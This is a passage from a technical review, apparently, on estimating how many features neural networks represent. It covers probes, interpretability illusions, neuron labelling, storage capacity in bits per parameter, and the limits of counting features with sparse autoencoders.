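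The same problem affects the probes. If a probe needs three neurons to recognise a concept, the concept may share all three with other concepts, or it may be a combination of three finer features that each have their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues give two examples:

- "Is an athlete" could be a union of neurons for different sports. In that case only one of the neurons fires for each athlete, and a researcher can check this.
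- "Is a living female soccer player" could be an intersection of neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. All three then fire together, just as they would if the concept were in superposition.

They did in fact find separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive.

Finer features could explain the "social security" result too. If the three neurons each detected a different broad property that the phrase has, their sum would single it out without any packing. The long lists of unrelated phrases make this less likely, but phrases can look unrelated because we haven't recognised what they share, just as cat faces and car fronts looked unrelated for years.

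A larger model may also split one feature of a smaller model into several. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model could have separate neurons for abbreviations, for constants in Python code and for people shouting online, where a small model has one neuron for capital letters. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model, even if no neuron were shared between features.

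Probe accuracy alone is weak evidence that a network has learned a concept. In Ye and colleagues' tests, sparse probes scored 0.827 on the neurons of the trained Gemma layer and 0.798 on a layer with random weights. A probe can succeed where the network has learned nothing, as with the random networks that make every AND readable. The French neuron is better evidence because removing it changed the model's predictions.

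### Patterns in random directions

People can also find convincing patterns where no neuron is involved. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested this on a language model that represents each sentence with 768 numbers. They showed annotators sets of ten sentences from one of four collections of text. Some sets had the highest values on one of the 768 coordinates, others had the highest values along a random direction, and the rest were random. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether it was random:

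| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate ("neuron") | 25 | 20 (80%) |
| Random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) |

The patterns also changed with the text. Coordinate 221 picked out questions about the meaning of songs on the website Quora, sentences that began with a date on Wikipedia, and people taking objects from pockets and cases in novels. On average, a coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

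Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the model arranges sentences. The model places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along the same direction form a different cluster in each collection.

This illusion weakens the early count of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Geva and colleagues required a pattern to occur in three of 25 fragments because that would be unlikely among random sentences, but the fairer comparison is with the top fragments along a random direction. However, Bolukbasi's "neurons" are coordinates of the model's final output vector and don't come directly after a nonlinearity. The neurons in Gurnee's study do, and they did better than random directions. The illusion therefore doesn't refute every label,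 but a study can't establish how many patterns belong to the neurons without testing random directions.

### One word with two meanings

To measure how much neurons respond to the form of a word rather than its meaning, Ait Hou and Hwa, in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared pairs of sentences of four kinds:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" and "bank", both financial | "bank" (financial) and "bank" (of a river) |
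| Different word | "bank" and "lender" | "bank" and an unrelated word |

They used 407 nouns and verbs from a collection of text in which people had marked the sense of each word. For each pair, they measured how similar the neurons' activations were at the target word. They then calculated the lexical contribution ratio:

R = (S_word − S_meaning) / (S_both − S_neither)

Here S is the average similarity of pairs that share only the word, only the meaning, both, or neither. R would be 1 if neurons responded only to the word and −1 if they responded only to the meaning.

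R was positive in all nine models tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which suggests that later layers separate the senses better. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, R was 0.45, and the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared only a word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only a meaning.

Among the inputs with ambiguous words that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons, about 57% of pairs shared a word form. That is a share of input pairs, not of mislabeled neurons. When Ait Hou and Hwa adjusted the standard score to account for word detectors, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2 lost their polysemantic label, and the average across layers was 10.4%. They consider these figures conservative because they adjusted for only the clearest word detectors. Most of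 the flagged neurons still need another explanation, but counting both senses of "bank" as concepts for a word detector overstates its total by one.

### Several labels for each neuron

Newer methods use language models to give each neuron several labels. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that collects 1,000 texts that strongly activate a neuron, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and asks a language model to label each cluster. Every neuron gets five labels because the researchers chose that number, so the number of labels doesn't measure how many concepts a neuron has.

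It does test the labels, however. For each label, a language model writes ten new texts that fit it, and the researchers check whether these texts activate the neuron more than ordinary texts do. Chance would give a score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. They tested 60 neurons in each of two models. In GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five labels scored 0.85 on average, while the mean over all five was 0.65. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.71 and 0.52.

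The best label's score is inflated because it is the highest of five. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL's neurons labels from other neurons, the best still scored 0.65, though the mean fell to 0.52. Llama's own labels therefore did no better on average than mismatched labels did in GPT-2 XL. The labels for a typical Llama neuron were also almost as different from each other as randomly chosen ones. That could mean the neurons are very polysemantic, but given the low scores, many of the labels are probably wrong.

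*NeuronScope*, by Liu and colleagues, lets the number of labels vary. GPT-4o describes what a neuron's strongest texts have in common and splits the descriptions into single conditions. A clustering program then groups similar conditions, and each group gets one label. To test a label, another model uses it to predict the neuron's activity on new text. The results across four layers of each model were:

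| Model | Average labels per neuron | Correlation with real activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.56–0.59 |

These labels predict real activity to some extent, but they aren't all distinct concepts. One Llama neuron has six labels, all about computer code. Three describe comments or the "#" symbol that starts them, two describe faulty or unfinished code, and one describes the plus signs that mark new lines in a list of changes. A stricter reader might count only one to three features. Liu and colleagues chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, and these may respond to more things than a typical neuron.

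### From labels to a count of features

Even if every label is correct, these lists are too short to show that the layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. Five labels for each of 200 Llama neurons make about 1,000 labels, and the layer has 14,336 neurons. Labelling the whole layer would give over 70,000 labels, but the same concept would be counted once for every neuron that responds to it.

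We can correct for this if we know how many neurons each concept uses. Suppose a neuron responds to a concepts on average, and a concept activates b neurons on average. Counting the connections from either side gives the same total, so m × a = n × b, and the number of features per neuron is

n/m = a/b

The layer has more features than neurons only if a is larger than b. In the small network that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, a was about 10.9 and b about 5.45, so a/b was about 2, which is the correct number of functions per neuron.

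For language models, b is very uncertain. Gurnee and colleagues usually found between one and five neurons that stood out for each compound word, but the top 50 all predicted it well. If we combine these figures with Geva's 3.6 patterns per neuron as an illustration, n/m could be anywhere from 0.07 to 3.6, so we can't tell from the labels whether the layer is packed.

Lists of labels also tend to miss rare features, features spread thinly over many neurons, and whatever a neuron does when it is only weakly active. In the PRISM tests, the best labels drawn from the weakest quarter of a neuron's activations scored 0.69, about the same as labels for random sentences. Such lists also leave out concepts that don't fit human categories, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers have barely explored the ones that matter to a model's computation. Some of the 36 Gemma neurons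 without a clear pattern may respond to concepts like these.

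## Facts stored per parameter in trained language models

Counting what a language model has learned from ordinary text is hard, because nobody has a list of what it could have learned. Researchers can avoid this by writing the training text themselves and making up its facts at random. The model can't guess these facts, so it can answer correctly only if its weights contain them. Its correct answers therefore give a measured lower bound, in bits, on what the trained model stores.

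### From loss to stored bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on the biographies of invented people. For each person, they chose at random from lists of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two genders, then stated these details in English sentences with varied wording and order. The lists allow about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ combinations, so specifying one person's details takes 47.6 bits.

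A language model gives a probability to each possible continuation of a text. If it gives the correct value a probability q, it is still missing log₂(1/q) bits. A birth date contains 16 bits, so a model that gives the correct date a probability of one half is missing one bit and has stored the other 15. Allen-Zhu and Li added up these amounts for N people:

stored bits ≥ N × (27.3 − name loss) + N × (47.6 − value loss)

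Each loss is the average number of bits missing per person, and 27.3 is the number of bits needed to pick one of the 160 million possible names. The calculation leaves out connecting words such as "was born on", which contain no facts about the person.

If a model has perfectly learned the biographies of a million people, its value loss is zero. It can't predict whose biography comes next, so its name loss is log₂ of a million, or 19.9 bits. It has therefore stored at least 7.3 + 47.6 bits per person, or about 55 million bits in total.

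The proof uses the same kind of counting as Adler and Shavit's limit on computed features. If each of F facts has T possible values, there are T^F possible sets of facts, so a model that could learn any one of these sets perfectly needs at least F·log₂ T bits. Allen-Zhu and Li extend this to models that make errors and also have to learn the names. Their bound is an average over random datasets and, like Adler and Shavit's, sets no minimum for a single fixed task.

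### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2 models with between one million and 500 million parameters on facts about up to ten million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned the whole dataset almost perfectly if storing it required at most 1.8 bits per parameter. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models stored at least 1 bit per parameter.

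After further training on questions about half of the people, the models could also use their stored facts to answer questions about the other half. Only models close to their capacity were noticeably worse at answering these questions than at completing the original sentences.

The training text strongly affects how much of the capacity a model uses. In one experiment, seven eighths of the text described 100 million people who each appeared too rarely for the models to learn about them. When each useful fact in the rest of the text appeared 100 times, the models' capacity for those facts fell by as much as a factor of 20. Allen-Zhu and Li predict that a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, more than they estimate English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. This prediction assumes that each fact appears often enough, so existing models of that size may store less.

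Capacity depends more on the number of weights than on how much the model computes with them. Allen-Zhu and Li found that splitting models into 32 "experts", so that they used 8.8% of their parameters on any one token, lowered capacity per parameter by only a factor of 1.3. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeated the biography test on models that run the same layers several times. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports that these extra passes didn't raise capacity.

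### Why random strings give a higher figure

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained GPT-2 models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore contains 11 bits, and each string contains 704. They measured memorisation as the information in the dataset minus the bits needed to encode it with the model's help. As the dataset grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 strings.

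Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on capacity because gradient descent might not find the best weights. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision wasn't used for storage.

The two studies count different things. In the random strings, every token is information to memorise, and the model always predicts it from the same preceding tokens. The 2-bit figure for the biographies counts only the names and values, although the model also uses its weights to learn English sentences and to find the same fact in different wordings. The studies also used models of different sizes and trained them differently, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the data.

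*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they store, combines the two results into a range of 2–4 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used Morris and colleagues' method on data with random labels and measured about 0.78 bits per parameter, which is below that range.

### How many facts one layer can hold

These figures are for whole models. Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLPs contain the neurons discussed so far. Several groups have studied how many facts a single MLP can hold. They treat a fact as a link between two vectors, such as one for "France" and one for "Paris". The MLP stores the fact if its output for "France" has a larger inner product with the vector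 for "Paris" than with the vector for any other possible answer.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that an MLP with m neurons and an input of width d can store nearly m × d facts, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the vectors are random. This capacity is nearly proportional to the MLP's number of weights, and the MLPs they trained followed the same pattern. Overlapping directions make this possible. They point out that a single d-by-d matrix can store only d facts if the input vectors are perpendicular, but nearly d² if they are random.

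For the single matrix, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated the exact limit for large d. The number of facts F satisfies

F·ln F = d²/2

and *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) contains a proof. At d = 4,096, this gives about 628,000 facts, or 0.72 bits per weight. The matrices that Giorlandino and colleagues trained, which were of moderate size, stored slightly more than this formula predicts.

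By the same counting argument as before, an MLP that can store any set of F facts needs on the order of F·log F parameters. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, designed weights that achieve this optimal scaling when the answer vectors are well spread out. MLPs trained by gradient descent scaled in the same way but needed only about a twentieth as many parameters. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, designed weights that narrowed the gap to a factor of 6 to 10. These results are for invented facts, and Garcia, Liu and colleagues leave MLPs in pretrained language models to future work.

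An MLP that stores as many facts as it can is also hard to use inside a transformer. Attention layers pass it a slightly distorted version of the input vector, so the correct answer must score clearly higher than the others. Dugan and colleagues found that MLPs with a higher storage capacity were less usable inside a transformer.

### Converting bits into facts per neuron

An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has an input width of 768 and 3,072 neurons. Each neuron has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, or 1,536 parameters if we ignore biases. If the layer stores r bits per parameter and each fact contains b bits, then

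facts per neuron = 1,536 × r/b

With the facts from the biographies, this gives:

| Fact | Bits | Facts per neuron at 1 bit per parameter | At 2 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1 | 1,536 | 3,072 |
| Employer | 8.0 | 191 | 382 |
| Birth date | 16.0 | 96 | 192 |
| All six details | 47.6 | 32 | 65 |

At 2 bits per parameter, the whole layer could hold about 588,000 birth dates. But the number per neuron depends on what counts as a fact, and it grows with the input width because a neuron in a wider model has more weights.

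The calculation assumes the layer holds its proportional share of the model's information. Allen-Zhu and Li's results give little support for this. With 1,000 appearances per fact, models without MLPs still stored about 2 bits per parameter, so attention layers can hold the facts. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts in either its attention or its MLP. Allen-Zhu and Li also mention, without publishing the data, that removing a model's last layer can destroy far more than that layer's share of the knowledge, which suggests the model spreads facts over several layers. Even at 8 bits per weight, the rest of GPT-2 Small would have room for everything the model stores at 2 bits per parameter, so the whole-model figure doesn't guarantee that a particular MLP stores any facts.

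In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorise 49,920 random facts about 16,640 entities. A width of 19 was enough, which means 76 neurons, or about 657 facts per neuron. But most of the information must be in the embedding table, the list of vectors that represent the entities and relations, which contains 99% of the parameters. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, so the other 4,617 parameters would need to hold about 152 bits each to store them all, far more than a 32-bit number can hold. Across all its parameters, the model stores an average of about 2.2 bits each, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

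*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) also found that training the embeddings can reduce the width a model needs to memorise facts. To memorise 16 relations, a model needed a width of 128 with trainable embeddings and 512 with embeddings fixed at random values.

### Many facts from few features

Even if we knew how many facts a layer held, it might represent them with far fewer features. Allen-Zhu and Li's largest dataset for the 1,000-appearance test had ten million people with six random details each, or 60 million facts. The details use only 1,105 distinct values if we count months, days and years separately. The names combine three parts with 400, 400 and 1,000 options. That makes 2,905 properties, fewer than the 4,096 neurons in one MLP layer of the model they trained on this dataset.

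The model still has to respond to combinations of name parts, since two people with the same surname usually have different employers. It might develop a feature for each person, or use neurons that each respond to many combinations and together produce the right answer. We can't determine which of these it does from the number of correct answers.

In Dugan and colleagues' design, a network can store facts without a separate feature for each one. They give one set of incoming weights random values, then solve a system of linear equations for another set so that the network gets all the facts right. Changing a single fact can change the solution for many neurons. Counting each correct answer as a feature would amount to counting the entries in a lookup table.

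The standard for a stored fact also differs from the standard for a readable feature. A fact counts as stored as long as the correct answer scores higher than the alternatives. Giorlandino and colleagues found that the best matrices raise the correct scores just above the highest competing ones. Such a small margin doesn't guarantee that a decoder could read a feature's value to within a stated tolerance.

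The same number of facts can also require very different widths. Basareh and colleagues arranged 9,216 facts in several ways, from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations. The smallest width that worked ranged from 6 to about 46. When the facts had a pattern, such as "if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling", models could often memorise the same number of facts with a smaller width.

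Ordinary text has many more patterns that a model can use. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, they memorised less of each passage and began to learn patterns that also helped with new text. A feature like "is written in French" might help a model predict millions of passages without storing any particular fact, so counting the facts stored in a layer can miss some of its features.

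## Counting features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches a layer's activations for directions that might be features. Researchers don't have to think of the features in advance, as they do with probes and invented facts. The published claims that language models hold millions of features come from sparse autoencoders.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A researcher first runs the language model on a large amount of text and records one layer's activation vector h at each token. The autoencoder turns h into a list z of D numbers, the values of its latents, and rebuilds h from them:

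z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec has length 1 and is one latent's direction in the layer's m-dimensional space. D is usually many times larger than m. In the original version, training minimises the average over tokens of

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_D)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector, and the second is an L1 penalty that keeps most latents inactive. Newer versions control the number of active latents more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a JumpReLU version, in which each latent has its own learned threshold and the penalty is λ times the number of active latents.

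The L1 penalty keeps latents from activating on weak features. If h contains a single feature of strength f along a latent's direction, the loss is (f − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = f − λ/2. The latent's activation is therefore λ/2 lower than the feature's strength, and if f is below λ/2, the latent doesn't activate at all.

The researcher has to choose D before training without knowing how many features the language model has, and nothing in the loss measures that number. Counting only live latents, those that activate on at least some inputs, doesn't solve the problem, because that count can also grow with D. *ELROND* (2026) describes autoencoders of six widths trained on the same 50,000 gradient vectors from an image-generating model. As the width rose from 2,048 to 65,536, the number of live latents rose from 1,497 to 9,228. Each doubling of the width increased the number by between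 41% and 49%, with no sign of levelling off.

### From thousands of latents to millions

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. The autoencoder they described in most detail had 4,096 latents, or eight per neuron. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were live, on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4.

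Other large totals come from adding up the latents of many autoencoders. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, has more than 30 million latents, but its creators cautioned that many of them probably overlap, so the total doesn't establish 30 million features. He and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents at three places in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. One 65,000-latent autoencoder at each place in all 28 layers gives a total of 5.5 million latents, but a feature that persists from layer to layer could account for dozens of them.

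A more careful approach is to count only the directions that recur across several autoencoders. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) did this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* for two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents and treated two latents as a match if their directions overlapped by at least 0.7. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent autoencoders had a match in every larger one. That makes roughly 3,000 directions in the Gemini model and 2,800 in the Nemotron model. Neither count exceeds the model's number of dimensions, which is 3,072 for Gemini and 4,096 for Nemotron.

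Their comparison of autoencoders trained on different collections of text gives larger numbers. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents, and between 26% and 59% of the directions in one had a match in another. That is about 4,300 to 9,700 directions, more than the number of dimensions in either model. Excluding latents with several possible matches hardly changed the percentages, so near-duplicates don't explain the result. This is decent evidence that the embeddings contain more recurring directions than dimensions. It doesn't show that either model uses each direction separately, and the vectors are the models' final outputs, not activations from a layer of neurons.

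### Splitting and merging

Suppose a layer has perpendicular directions for "in French" and "about cooking", and both features have strength 1 on a French recipe. An autoencoder with one latent for each feature incurs an L1 penalty of 2λ. If it has a spare latent, it can learn the combined direction "French cooking", which reconstructs the same vector with a single activation of √2 and reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The autoencoder then has three latents for two features. TopK training similarly favors the combined latent, because it takes up one of the k places instead of two.

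In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small autoencoder gives way to several narrower ones in a large autoencoder. Peng and colleagues followed a latent for words that begin with "a". As the autoencoders grew, the best single latent became worse at detecting these words, then improved again in the largest autoencoders. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller autoencoders as many active latents as the largest had, which suggests that too tight a limit on active latents caused the splitting.

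Peng and colleagues expect a large enough autoencoder to contain both broad and narrow features. In the largest Gemini autoencoder, they found 114,762 pairs in which one latent seemed to be a special case of another. Some of these pairs form chains, such as food, potatoes and hash browns. Some of the narrow latents may only be combinations of other features, and we can't identify which ones from the autoencoder's loss.

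Merging lowers the count. One latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini autoencoder responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest autoencoder had a separate latent for each. Merging is also common when features often occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* gives a toy example in which an autoencoder had three latents for four concepts, with at most two latents active at a time. Each latent started out close to a single concept, but training turned the latents into mixtures because this reduced the error.

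### Different seeds, different latents

If latents correspond to features of the model, autoencoders trained from different random seeds should find the same ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* with 96 autoencoders that differed only in their seed. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and was trained on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent from one run had a match in 75% of the others. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

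A second run would therefore contain matches for about 12,300 of the first run's latents, whereas the largest version of GPT-2 is 1,600 dimensions wide. A one-to-one matching rule gave almost the same matches, so the figure doesn't come from counting one latent repeatedly. This is probably the best latent count available for a language model, but a recurring latent isn't necessarily a separate feature. If French recipes are common enough in the text, every run might learn the same unnecessary "French cooking" latent.

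The unstable latents, those that didn't recur, had less effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of latents from the rebuilt activations. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents were active less often, but removing the stable latents still harmed predictions far more. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents were also more likely to mention fragments of words. The term "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the descriptions of stable latents.

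The directions of the unstable latents still lie mostly in the same lower-dimensional region in every run, so these latents aren't simply noise, but each run divides up the region differently. A plane can be covered by three directions or by thirty, so the number of latents in such a region is weak evidence of what the model stores there.

Stability also depends on k, the number of latents active at a time. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), after a billion tokens of training, about 64% of latents were stable across seeds when k was 64, 56% when k was 128, and almost none when k was 256. A researcher who counted only stable latents could therefore get a count near zero just by changing k.

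### Unexplained activation and missed features

Every autoencoder leaves part of the activation unexplained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that a JumpReLU autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B explained 85% of the variance, with about 160 of its 73,728 latents active per token. The other 15% might contain more features, or structure that isn't made of sparse directions.

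Even a nearly perfect reconstruction could miss many rare features. Suppose 100 features of similar strength are active on a typical token, and the layer also has 100,000 features that are each active on one token in a million. Together, the rare features add an average of 0.1 active features per token, or about 0.1% of the activity. An autoencoder could miss all 100,000 and still explain around 99.9% of the variance.

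Korznikov and colleagues tested how many features autoencoders find when the true features are known. They built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder found 99.9% of the directions. Three other designs found almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of them matched only three directions with an overlap above 0.8.

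In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, and the others found 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. The researchers had set the number of latents to equal the number of real features, but most latents in every autoencoder didn't match a real feature.

This was a hard test because the 100 dimensions left little room to spare. For 3,200 features with 20 active, the expression k·ln(n/k) for sparse optimisation is about 101. TopK's success with equally common features shows the directions could be found, but we shouldn't assume that autoencoders recover only 7–9% of the features in a language model.

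### Nearly frozen directions

Korznikov and colleagues also asked whether the usual tests of latents would notice if the directions were mostly random. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B whose directions had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These "soft-frozen" autoencoders scored almost as well as normal ones:

| Test | Normal training | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
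| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A soft-frozen direction can still learn a good deal, because an overlap of 0.8 with its starting direction lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough for a direction that starts perpendicular to a feature to reach an overlap of 0.6 with it. Training the directions helps, since explained variance fell to 0.58 when the researchers froze them completely.

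The seed comparisons also suggest that ordinary latents are not close to random. If two soft-frozen latents started in unrelated directions and both turned as far as they could towards the same perpendicular feature, they would overlap by only 0.36, well short of the 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues required for a match. The soft-frozen result is compatible with trained latents being meaningful, but it shows that a latent can have a convincing description, and even a useful effect on the model's output, without pointing closely along one of the model's features. A high score on these tests therefore doesn't justify adding a latent to a list of distinct features.

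### Errors in both directions

The errors change the count in different ways:

| Error | Effect on the count |
|---|---|
| One feature splits into several latents | Too high |
| A latent represents a combination of features that already have latents | Too high |
| The same feature has latents in several layers or runs, and all of them count | Too high |
| A latent fits a pattern in the activations that the model doesn't use | Too high |
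| Features that often occur together share a latent | Too low |
| Rare or weak features have no latent | Too low |
| Features remain in the unexplained part of the activation | Too low |

Nobody has measured whether the errors that lower the count outweigh those that raise it in a language model, so twelve million live latents could be an overestimate or an underestimate of the number of features in that layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

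### Effective features

Instead of counting all latents equally, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, weight them by how active they are. They add up each latent's values over a sample of inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives latent j a share pⱼ. They then calculate the entropy of these shares and its exponential:

H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

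F = exp(H(p))

They call F the number of effective features. It equals the number of latents if all are equally active, and falls towards 1 as a single latent dominates. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the layer's width m, so a value above 1 means that the layer has more effective features than neurons.

For a layer of two neurons and an autoencoder with a handful of latents, the measure works like this:

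| Shares of activity | F | F/m |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | 3.30 | 1.65 |
| The same, with one 40% latent split in half | 4.35 | 2.18 |
| The same, with the two 10% latents merged | 2.87 | 1.44 |

The last two rows, which both start from the second, show how the autoencoder's errors affect F. Splitting a latent with share p into two equal halves multiplies F by 2^p, and merging two equal latents divides F by a factor of the same form, even though the network hasn't changed in either case. Weighting by activity limits the effect of rare, doubtful latents, but it also makes F nearly insensitive to real features that are rare.

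F is better understood as a measure of how widely the activity spreads over the latents than as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, which is how Bereska and colleagues interpret it. Their interpretation can't be literally true in general, because two independent features with 90% and 10% of the activity give F = 1.38, but a linear decoder needs two dimensions to read both exactly.

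To validate the measure, they trained 100 of Elhage and colleagues' toy autoencoders, each with 20 features and five neurons, at different levels of sparsity. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 40 latents on each one's activations. The estimates of F/m had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values from the toy networks' weights, so the measure can rank small networks by how densely they pack features. The correlation doesn't show that the absolute values are right, since estimates that were always double the reference values would have a correlation of 1.

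In another test, on a 64-neuron network that learned simple yes-or-no tasks, F levelled off as the sparse autoencoder grew, as long as λ was at least 0.1. At λ = 0.01, F kept growing, and at λ = 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. A plateau is reassuring, but it depends on the researcher's choice of λ.

### Effective features in trained networks

Bereska and colleagues applied the measure to Pythia-70M, using published autoencoders with 32,768 latents. In the second MLP layer, about 21,000 latents were active on their sample. The paper gives F for this layer as 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another, and describes the layer as packing 20 features per neuron. That ratio comes from dividing 10,000 by 512, the length of the MLP's output vector. But the MLP has 2,048 neurons, so it has 2.7 or 4.9 effective features per neuron, depending on which value of F is right.

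Not every network shows packing by this measure. Small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences had about 12 and 10 effective features, respectively. When the researchers reduced the width of these networks, F fell too and the networks eventually stopped working, but F/m didn't rise above 1. This is probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input, which makes interference too harmful.

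Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs with small changes designed to fool it, gave less predictable results. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that interference between features makes networks easier to fool, in which case adversarial training should reduce packing. Bereska and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. The number of effective features rose to as much as twice the original with two classes, but fell by up to 60% with ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In the deep network ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their features while the late layers gained up to four times as many.

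These results contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces packing. The results are weaker evidence about the number of features, because adversarial training changes the activations and may also change how often a sparse autoencoder splits or merges features. Bereska and colleagues used the same autoencoder settings for every network, but that doesn't guarantee the same errors in each one. They recommend using F to compare networks, not as a literal count.

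### When recovery is provable

Peng and colleagues prove that an autoencoder finds true features under some conditions. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most k features from a fixed set, that a decoder can tell the features' directions apart, and that no feature always comes with another. An autoencoder with D latents, the right sparsity and an error close to the best possible must then recover every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the D most common.

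The theorem would give the kind of lower bound we want if we knew its constant and the features' frequencies. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i². The theorem then guarantees that on the order of √D latents are true features, which is about 360 for D = 131,072, ignoring the constant. The autoencoders in Peng and colleagues' simulations recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees. But the theorem assumes that a fixed set of features exists, which their experiments support but don't prove.

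*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* contains a proof that a particular training method recovers all n features. The method sets each latent's bias so that the latent is active on a chosen fraction of inputs. The main conditions are:

- Each activation vector is a sum of a few features, with no negative values.
- The feature directions are random.
- All features are strong enough and roughly equally common.
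- The biases lie in a suitable range, and there are enough latents.
- When one feature is present, any other given feature is present much less than 1/√n of the time.

The last condition is very strict. With a million features, no feature can occur in even 0.1% of the inputs that contain another, which rules out pairs like "Christmas" and "December". The condition also seems to matter in practice. In simulations with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as the co-occurrence rate approached 1/√n, or about 6%.

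The required number of latents is less realistic. With three features active at a time and each latent active on 1% of inputs, the formula gives about a million latents per feature. The simulations needed at most about three, probably because the proof assumes latents learn independently, while in real training, once one latent has learned a feature, the others no longer tend to learn it.

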